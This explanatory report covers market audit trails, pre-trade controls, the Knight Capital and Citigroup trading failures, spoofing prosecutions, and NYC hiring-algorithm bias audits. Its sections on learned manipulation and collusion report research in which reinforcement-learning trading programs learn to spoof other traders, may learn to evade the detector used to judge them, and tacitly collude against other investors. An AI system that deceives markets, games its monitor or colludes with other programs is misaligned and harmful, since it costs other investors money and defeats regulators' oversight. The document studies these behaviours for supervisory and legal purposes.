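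The error may not matter for a small order in a busy stock, but it mattered a great deal in August 2012, when a fault at the US broker Knight Capital sent a large number of unintended orders to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by more than 10%. Nobody can work out from the recorded prices exactly what those stocks would have traded at without Knight's orders.

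### Reconstructing the day from order records

Regulators therefore rely on reconstructing what happened, and for that they need records from every firm that handled an order. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Gensler (2023), who chaired the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that year, recalled that regulators had no consolidated order data at hand during the crash. Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a rule requiring the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a Consolidated Audit Trail. It adopted the rule, Rule 613, in 2012, and those organisations reported in July 2024 that the system was complete.

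The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that brokers and exchanges report to the system when they receive an order, where they send it, and every later change, cancellation and trade. Each firm has its own number for the order, and the system links these numbers into a chain. An investigator can therefore follow the pension fund's order from the broker to the exchanges and find the small orders into which the algorithm split it. An older system, which the SEC still uses to obtain customers' names, covers only completed trades, so it omits orders that a trader placed and then withdrew. Investigators need those orders to prove some kinds of manipulation.

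Investigators can put records from different firms in sequence only if the firms' clocks agree. US brokers must keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two brokers' clocks can therefore be up to 100 milliseconds apart, and a fast algorithm can place and cancel many orders in that time. Investigators can use the chain of numbers to sequence the records of a single order, since a broker must have sent it before the exchange received it, but not to tell whether one firm's sale came before or after another firm's unrelated order. EU rules that took effect in 2018 set a limit of 100 microseconds for high-frequency traders, which is 500 times tighter than the US limit.

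EU order records also carry codes for the algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that executed the order. The codes let an investigator separate one algorithm's orders from the rest of the firm's trading. But they don't identify which version of the software was running at the time, so the investigator also needs the firm's log of changes.

The US audit trail has become expensive to run. The SEC estimated in 2016 that it would cost about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The trail collected 154 trillion events in 2024, up from 109 trillion in 2022. In January 2026, the SEC removed the requirement to collect customers' details. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trading across brokers, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is.

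The SEC now wants to run the Consolidated Audit Trail itself. On November 20, it proposed repealing Rule 613 and paying for the system with money from Congress (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or an organisation it chooses. The proposal keeps the 50-millisecond limit but allows one second for clocks that record only manual order events and allocation reports (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years. The SEC is accepting comments until January 25, 2027.

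### Limits that apply before an order leaves

Order records don't prevent bad trades, so US and EU rules also require pre-trade controls, which are automatic limits that block an order before it reaches the market.

In the US, the SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would exceed its pre-set credit or capital limits. The controls must also catch apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

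The EU regulates algorithmic trading through Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on investment services, and through more detailed technical standards called RTS 6. The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after it left the EU. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, lists the pre-trade controls in Article 15 of RTS 6 in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Firms must reject orders priced too far from the market, cap the value and volume of each order, limit the number of messages they send, and halt a strategy after it has repeated itself a set number of times. They also need a kill function that cancels all their unexecuted orders at once if these controls fail.

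Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, are mandatory. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader but let the order through if the trader insists.

An auditor can replay a conventional pre-trade control, though not the trading itself, because the control acts before anyone else in the market can react. If the limit is $5 billion, the auditor can enter a $10 billion order in a test copy of the system and see whether it is rejected. As with other automated controls, one test for each kind of case may be enough as long as nobody changes the limit. This method works even if the trading algorithm makes random choices.

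RTS 6 also requires firms to test their algorithms before deployment and after every material change. Firms check that an algorithm works with the exchange's systems and run it through scenarios. They also test whether their own systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Every year, each firm's risk managers must assess its systems, governance and overall compliance with Article 17, and senior management must approve the result. ESMA wants firms to go through RTS 6 article by article in this self-assessment and give reasons for each conclusion.

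### Retraining, recalibration and AI

ESMA published the briefing on February 26, 2026, after it and national authorities had reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust". The briefing is guidance for national supervisors. It creates no new duties, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it.

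Some of the guidance closes loopholes. ESMA says the rules apply if a computer chose the price, timing or quantity, even if a person approves every order. It also defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a particular trading objective and results in observable behaviour, so that supervisors can trace disorderly trading to the strategy behind it. Firms could otherwise group many different activities into one "strategy" to reduce the number of tests, or claim to have thousands of strategies.

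The passage on machine learning is less clear. ESMA defines a material change as one that could affect an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules, and firms must test after such a change. Retraining a machine learning component almost always meets this definition, because firms retrain a component to change what it does. But ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which "good practice would be to consider retesting", which is much weaker than a requirement. A firm could cite that sentence to defend not testing. The definition seems the better guide, because it interprets a duty in RTS 6, whereas the list only describes good practice.

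ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if an algorithm increases its order size by 0.5% every night, its orders will be about 3.5 times as large after 250 trading days. A firm that compares each version only with the previous night's will never see a change worth testing. ESMA doesn't say how much accumulated change is too much, but a firm could set its own limit beforehand, compare each new version with the last one it tested, and retest when the difference exceeds that limit.

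ESMA bases its demand for explanations on Article 2 of RTS 6, which requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. It concludes that the algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This goes further than Article 2, because a compliance officer can understand in general how a neural network trades without being able to explain why it made a particular sale. ESMA doesn't specify which kind of explanation it wants, and notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. It suggests that supervisors look at how firms cover AI in their annual self-assessments. The EU's AI Act adds little, since it does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

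In the briefing, ESMA accepts that some systems vary from run to run and doesn't require their signals to repeat exactly. It expects firms to consider whether their trading signals come from "deterministic or non-deterministic technologies" when they set pre-trade limits, and it names generative AI among the newer methods. If a language model could respond to the same news with an order to buy either 1,000 or 50,000 shares, the firm should set a limit that prevents the larger order from causing harm.

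A firm that rents an algorithm remains fully responsible for it. ESMA wants the firm to have access to the vendor's test documents and records, and to be able to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent.

### What ten trading firms had not written down

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes how well ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, complied with RTS 6 in practice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, based the review on process evidence. It read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms about particular points.

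All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and at many of them an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's servers. Their records were weaker, and some self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and compliance training. Some firms had tested their algorithms without a formal testing policy, and poorly defined procedures for testing against an exchange's systems sometimes led to poor records. In some cases, the firm's list of algorithms didn't name the people allowed to operate them, or the firm hadn't recorded who was responsible for the pre-trade controls.

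Some firms had no clear written definition of a material change. This may be the most serious gap, because the duty to retest depends on that definition, and without it neither the firm nor the FCA can tell whether a missing test was a breach. Better-run firms also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial.

The FCA found that firms tested their algorithms in simulated markets, using invented scenarios, recorded periods of stress, or both. A recorded crisis has the same limitation as the pension fund's rerun, because the other traders in the recording can't respond to the new algorithm. Firms partly made up for this by introducing algorithms slowly and watching small pilot trades in the live market. Firms that used another company's algorithm relied on the vendor's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendor had developed it.

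The review describes most of these gaps as occurring at "some firms" or "in some cases", without a count, so it doesn't show how common they are. It also doesn't link any of them to a trading loss.

### Knight Capital: a missing limit on the whole firm

In 2012, Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician forgot to copy it to one of them. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped when a counter showed that an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

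On the morning of August 1, the eighth server therefore kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and lost over $460 million.

The SEC traced the fault back through nine years of changes and omissions. It didn't need to recreate the market, because the fault was in the orders Knight sent, regardless of how other traders responded. The SEC also found that the router had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, and that Knight had no limit on its total exposure that would automatically stop trading. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding it did not block any orders. Senior staff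 saw the account filling up on a screen that did not show the limit. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers send faulty orders too.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails came in time to serve as a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

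Knight had also reviewed its controls under the market access rule. In the first review, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Such a review can miss a control that the firm lacks, even if it describes the existing ones accurately. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when the certificate should have said that the controls did comply. The SEC treated this as a separate violation, though correct wording would not have stopped any of the orders.

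Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the market access rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. In its briefing, ESMA now expects firms to guard against this kind of fault by comparing the running total of child orders with the original order, so that an algorithm stuck in a loop cannot keep trading.

### The Nordic flash crash: 711 warnings and no limit on the basket

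The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an error by a trader at Citigroup in London on May 2, 2022. The trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed the value into the field for the number of units and created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

At 8:56, the order system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 lines visible. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override without scrolling down. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. The trader overrode the soft blocks and clicked "OK" on a final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion.

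Citigroup's trading system rejected another $7 billion and began selling the remaining $189 billion in small pieces scheduled over the rest of the day. As the orders went out, further controls suspended 242 of them, worth $163 billion, but no control stopped the other $26 billion or so. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled everything at 9:10. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in thirteen countries, and it lost $48 million.

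The main missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013. The London desk had a hard block on each stock, but it was set at $2 billion. The average position in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so an order of that size could pass. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million.

The investigators couldn't measure how much of the fall in share prices Citigroup had caused. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, but both regulators write only that the sales coincided with a fall in share prices. They knew the times and sizes of the orders, but not what prices would have done without them. They didn't have to measure the effect, because the rules require effective controls against erroneous orders, whether or not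 such orders move the market.

Citigroup's monitoring teams also had the information in time. The team that normally watched the desk's orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed a colleague about the problem at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In June 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors tested 19 controls in the business that included the London desk. They judged all 19 to be operating effectively but four to be poorly designed, and rated the controls 79% effective overall. As at Knight, testing the existing controls did not reveal that one was missing. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one by one, without following an order through all of them.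 Sending an oversized basket through the whole chain in a test environment might have exposed the gap, and would not have required a realistic market.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

In both failures, detailed records helped investigators explain the error but did little to limit the damage on the day. At Citigroup, automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the mistaken basket, while hundreds of alerts depended on someone reading them. Better use of records beforehand could still have helped, because Citigroup would have found the missing block if it had compared the London desk's list of controls with New York's at any time in the previous nine years.

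## How is manipulation proved from a pattern of orders?

Knight and Citigroup sent their orders by mistake, so regulators only had to show that the firms' controls were inadequate. A trader who deceives the market may stay within every limit, and investigators then have to infer the trader's intent from the orders.

The standard example is spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders the trader intends to cancel. Suppose corn futures, which are contracts to buy or sell corn later at a price agreed now, are trading at $3.05 a bushel. A trader who wants to pay $3.00 enters a small order to buy at that price, then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders see what looks like a large supply and lower their prices. After buying at $3.00, the trader cancels the large orders. The corn example comes from *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a ruling by the Seventh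 Circuit, a US appeals court, in the criminal case against a futures trader.

Spoofing works because traders watch the order book, the list of orders still waiting for a match. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas measured how traders on Nasdaq reacted to it in April 2023. When the volume waiting to buy Apple shares at the best price was more than twice the volume waiting to sell, orders to buy immediately arrived almost nine times as often as when the imbalance was reversed.

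### How surveillance raises and closes alerts

Exchanges, brokers and trading firms run software that searches order records for suspicious sequences. A simple rule might raise an alert when a trader cancels a large order within a second of trading on the opposite side. Statistical models learn from examples, but real orders are rarely labelled reliably as manipulative or legitimate. *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques* (Veryzhenko, Nasrallah and Garcia, 2024) therefore combines real order books with an artificial market in which everything can be traced.

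Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, also trained detectors on a simulated market, giving them 20 consecutive actions by one trader at a time. The detector Byrd chose for later experiments missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 honest ones. A weaker version, given only whether each order was to buy or sell, wrongly flagged 3,411 honest sequences, less than 1%. But spoofing made up 3% of Byrd's data and is probably much rarer in real markets. If one sequence in 10,000 were spoofing, more than 98% of the weaker detector's alerts would be false.

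Analysts have to expect to close most alerts. They rebuild the order book around each one and check what the trader could see at that moment, whether news had just come out, and whether the trader had done the same thing before. The sequence of events can settle whether the trader manipulated the price. In an example adapted from Byrd, a trader who places several buy orders, sells shares and then cancels the orders may have used them to raise the sale price, but this is impossible if the sale came before the orders.

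Analysts can also miss real manipulation. Cartea and colleagues point out that a spoofer can place misleading orders on one market and trade on another, so neither market's order book contains the whole sequence.

### What repetition adds

A single cancelled order doesn't prove manipulation, because traders routinely cancel orders. Coscia argued in his appeal that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. A trader may cancel because the price has moved, and a "fill-or-kill" order is cancelled automatically unless it can trade in full at once. The Seventh Circuit distinguished such orders from spoofing by what the trader intends when placing them: an honest trader wants the order to trade if certain conditions hold, whereas a spoofer never wants it to trade.

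Repetition makes coincidence less plausible. Suppose that, by chance, one in ten of an honest trader's cancellations comes just after a trade on the opposite side. If the cancellations are independent, the chance of six in a row doing so is one in a million. But repetition can't rule out an innocent habit. A market maker, a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell, may reprice all its orders after every trade, so its cancellations will follow its trades every time. Investigators therefore have to find something in the pattern that honest strategies don't produce.

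### Coscia: the fill rates and the programmer

In August 2011, Michael Coscia began trading futures with two programs he had commissioned. In one round of copper trading, he offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price and placed large buy orders at three rising prices just below his offer. After selling the five contracts, he placed orders to sell 184 more, bought five back one price step lower, and immediately cancelled the large sell orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over about ten weeks, he repeated this tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order.

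The court's figures compare his large orders with his own small ones and with other traders' orders:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders, or all his orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% of large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% of large orders | About 52% of his small orders |
| Share on the market for more than a second | 0.57% of large orders | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |
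| Average order size divided by average trade size | 1,592% for all his orders | 91% to 264% for other traders |

On the Chicago exchange, Coscia's small orders were filled at more than 400 times the rate of his large ones. Large orders may be harder to fill, but that can't easily explain a difference that large. Coscia also had two very different cancellation rates, while a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly the same size and have a single rate.

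These figures only describe what happened to the orders, but the prosecution had to prove that Coscia intended to cancel the large ones when he placed them. The most direct evidence came from Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs and testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually measured in milliseconds), when the small order had filled completely, or if a large order began to fill. It is hard to think of an honest reason to cancel an order because it has begun to fill. When the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, asked Coscia why the small orders had no similar rule, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

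The cancellation rules are process evidence, and they existed before the programs sent any orders. Investigators could learn the rules' purpose from Park without rerunning the programs. They also didn't have to estimate what copper would have cost without Coscia's orders, because a spoofing conviction doesn't require proof that the trader manipulated the market.

A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, he argued that his orders were real because other traders could accept them and sometimes did. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument and upheld the conviction in August 2017, but it did not set a fill rate below which trading becomes spoofing. It asked only whether a rational jury could have convicted him on the evidence as a whole, and acknowledged that no single piece of it necessarily proved spoofing.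 A prosecutor would have a harder case against a trader who filled 5% of his large orders and whose programmer did not testify.

### Thakkar: a function without proof of knowledge

Jitesh Thakkar's company developed software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. According to an account on LexBlog, prosecutors alleged that a "back-of-the-book" function kept Sarao's large orders last in the queue, which made it easier to cancel them before they traded. *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement between the two men. The jury could not agree on the two remaining charges of aiding and abetting spoofing. Ten of the twelve jurors reportedly favoured acquittal, and the government decided not to try Thakkar again.

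The function Thakkar built for Sarao resembled Coscia's cancellation rules, since both helped large orders avoid trading. But Coscia had asked for his rules and used them himself, whereas a programmer can build what a customer requests without knowing its purpose. Perkins Coie explains that the central question about Thakkar was whether he knew Sarao would use the software to spoof. The jury deadlocked, which did not settle the law. In Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, lawyers advise companies that provide technical services to traders to be ready to defend themselves.

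### Patterns that nobody programmed

Some trading systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. Such a system could learn to spoof without anyone asking it to place decoy orders.

Byrd tested this in a simulated market with 1,010 other traders, rewarding the program only for profit, minus a small fee for each request to the exchange. A version that could only buy, sell or wait made about $400 a day. A version that could also place buy orders below the market price and cancel them made about $62,000. On Byrd's spoofing detector, the second version scored 0.755, a hand-written spoofing strategy scored 0.842, and an honest strategy scored zero.

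Byrd then used the detector to steer the program away from spoofing. The program then scored below 0.08 and still made $20,000 to $22,000 a day. But Byrd judged the program with the same detector that had guided it, so the program may partly have learned to avoid detection. The high-frequency traders that the spoofing had exploited still lost about $85,000 a day on average, compared with less than $2,000 when the program could not place spoofing orders.

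Cartea and colleagues used Nasdaq data to calculate the best strategy for a market maker that could place only ordinary large and small orders, with no separate option to spoof. For every stock they examined, the best strategy included spoofing at some levels of risk tolerance, so an algorithm that found that strategy would spoof. But they did not run an algorithm in a live market, and their main calculation assumes that a large order always tilts the order book in the desired direction. For Cisco and Intel, their conditions hold only if it does so at least 80% of the time.

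Evidence for another kind of learned manipulation is weaker. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained a program on 500 simulated trading rounds. It learned to buy for 20 steps, pushing the price up, and then sell everything in the last step. In 1,000 further rounds, it made a statistically significant profit at the two lower levels of volatility, but not at the level estimated from Microsoft's share price. The reward formula also favoured buying at each step, and when the researchers reversed the sign, the program sold first. The formula may therefore have led the program to buy first and sell later.

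### Intent in the US, effects in the EU

Under the US definition, an order is spoofing only if the trader meant, when placing it, to cancel it before it could trade. If a program learned the pattern on its own, a prosecutor would have to find a person with that intent. Byrd cites CFTC guidance that reckless conduct is not spoofing, and concludes that inadvertent spoofing by a program may not be a violation. If so, the spoofing rule would not cover firms that deploy a profit-seeking program without checking what it has learned.

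The definition also misses some deliberate deception. Cartea and colleagues found situations in which a market maker's best strategy was to have its misleading order filled, because it could then quickly reverse the trade at a profit. A trader who planned this would not intend to cancel the order. The spoofing ban applies only to commodities markets, so a case about shares would have to rely on older laws against manipulation.

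The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, also defines manipulation partly by its effects. The definition includes placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader establishes that the order had legitimate reasons and conformed with an accepted market practice. A regulator could therefore act against a firm whose program had learned to spoof, without having to prove that anyone wanted it to. EU countries must also have criminal penalties for serious cases, but they need only apply them to intentional manipulation.

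The EU test still requires judgement, because the indicators of manipulation listed in an annex don't necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves. A high cancellation rate therefore isn't enough in the EU either. *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* (Poelzig and Dittrich, 2025), which covers insider dealing, points out that lawmakers also designed the regulation with humans and rule-based algorithms in mind. It may be difficult to decide whether a learned strategy's orders had a legitimate reason when its only instruction was to make money.

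When a program has learned its pattern of orders, investigators have no cancellation rules like Coscia's to read. They can instead examine the reward the firm chose, the tests it ran (which RTS 6 requires in the EU) and its response to alerts. If the firm's own surveillance flagged the program in March and the firm was still running it unchanged in June, staff would find it hard to claim they didn't know about the pattern.

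### Collusion without an agreement

Learning programs may also cooperate against everyone else in the market. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated trading programs that each received private information about an asset. The programs learned to trade on it less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, which raised their profits. When prices were informative, they returned to aggressive trading after a price movement that suggested one of them had stopped cooperating. In noisier markets, they often cooperated by mistake because they rarely tried aggressive trading again after a few unlucky results.

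The programs had no agreement, communication or intent. According to Dou and colleagues, current antitrust enforcement looks for explicit communication or shared intent, so it largely fails to address such behaviour. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion by definition requires a secret agreement. That objection to the word is fair, but other investors still lose money from the behaviour.

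Trading programs that learn do not always cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), one program competed aggressively with another and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. But the setting was zero-sum, meaning one program's gain was the other's loss, so cooperation could not benefit both.

Koulouris and Campajola (2026) tested for collusion by experiment in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*. They trained ten pairs of programs, each of which had to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods. Both programs in every pair had lower costs than the competitive benchmark because they sold more slowly at first. The researchers then forced one program to make a different first trade, which would have been profitable if the other had not reacted. In all 10,000 test cases, the other program responded by selling faster, which lowered the price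 and cost the first program more than it had gained.

Those cases came from only ten trained pairs in a market with almost no random price movement, so they provide little more information than ten or twenty independent cases. The experiment also covered only one kind of deviation. But a regulator could use the same method on a frozen copy of a firm's program by changing a rival's trade in a simulation and observing the response. If the firm had kept the version that traded, this would give evidence of how the program behaves without requiring proof of intent.

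## What did the first audits of hiring algorithms accept as proof?

A woman rejected by screening software can't tell whether it would have advanced a man with the same CV. Auditors therefore compare how often applicants in each group succeed. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 5, 2023, requires this comparison. The city was the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

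### What the law requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. According to DCWP (2023), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must arrange the audit, even though it usually rents the tool from a vendor. It must also publish information about the audit and notify applicants. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day.

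The tool must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Of two employers that rent the same tool, therefore, only one may need an audit.

The auditor groups applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that advances. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get the impact ratio. The employer publishes the rates and ratios, along with the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown.

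The law sets no minimum ratio. It also leaves the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

### How much one ratio can prove

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to the manufacturer for office jobs, and its screening tool advances 30 of the women and 40 of the men. The women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. That is below 0.8, the threshold US agencies use as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination (the "four-fifths rule").

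But with so few applicants, chance could explain the gap. The usual way to calculate a margin of error for a ratio is to work with its logarithm, whose standard error here is

√(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/40 − 1/100) = 0.196

The 95% interval runs from 0.75 × e^(−1.96 × 0.196) to 0.75 × e^(1.96 × 0.196), or about 0.51 to 1.10. The data are therefore consistent with a tool that advances women about half as often as men, one that advances both equally often, or one that slightly favours women.

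If the rates stayed at 30% and 40%, the manufacturer would need about 180 applicants of each sex before the interval excluded equal rates, and about 3,500 of each to show that the true ratio was below 0.8. The law doesn't require the auditor to publish an interval.

A fixed threshold of 0.8 would also misjudge many tools. If a tool gave every applicant a 35% chance of advancing, about a quarter of audits with 100 women and 100 men would produce a ratio below 0.8. If the true ratio were 0.75, more than a third of such audits would produce 0.8 or higher. False alarms become more common as the number of groups grows, because the auditor compares each group with whichever one happened to do best. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. That avoids some very unreliable figures, but it mostly removes Indigenous applicants from the results.

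Missing data makes these ratios less certain. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits of hiring tools published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 83% of them, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose another 50 people applied to the manufacturer without stating their sex, and all were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 30 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.50. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.33. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

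### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees or uses criteria related to the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 if enough people applied. The law allows "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. Among audits that used such data, Gerchick and colleagues found some in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so those audits provided no evidence about the tool.

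Inconsistency can even improve the ratio. Suppose the manufacturer's tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, then develops a fault that replaces half of its decisions with a lottery in which everyone has a 35% chance. Women would now advance 32.5% of the time and men 37.5%, so the ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.87, and the tool would pass the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8.

For scoring tools, the median may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 50 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the manufacturer interviews only the ten highest scorers, all ten could be men.

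An audit also describes a past period, and the tool may have changed since. Gerchick and colleagues had trouble comparing audits from 2023 and 2024 because, without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a tool had changed substantially from one audit to the next. The data may not come from the employer that publishes the audit, since the law lets auditors pool data from several employers. Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Job applicants reading an audit often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer they are applying to.

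### Who published an audit, and who checked

In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to look for audits as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

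The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since they might not have used such a tool or might have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

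Nearly all the impact ratios in the published reports were above 0.8, but employers may have withheld reports with lower ratios. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fines.

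Gerchick and colleagues may describe similar tools, even though 53% of their audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios. In one passage, Wright and colleagues count nine low ratios among the 386 in 13 reports. At that rate, a report with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of including a low one.

DCWP initially relied on complaints to find violations, but it had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Applicants often don't know that software rejected them, so the lack of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

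The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. When the staff tested the complaints process by calling the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

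All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. So the comparison shows that DCWP missed problems in the documents it read, but not how many employers failed to publish a required audit. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

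Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Two audits that companies commissioned themselves

Before the law existed, the vendors pymetrics and HireVue had commissioned audits of their own tools. Job applicants played short computer games made by pymetrics, and its software compared their results with those of the employer's successful employees. HireVue recorded video interviews and scored the answers.

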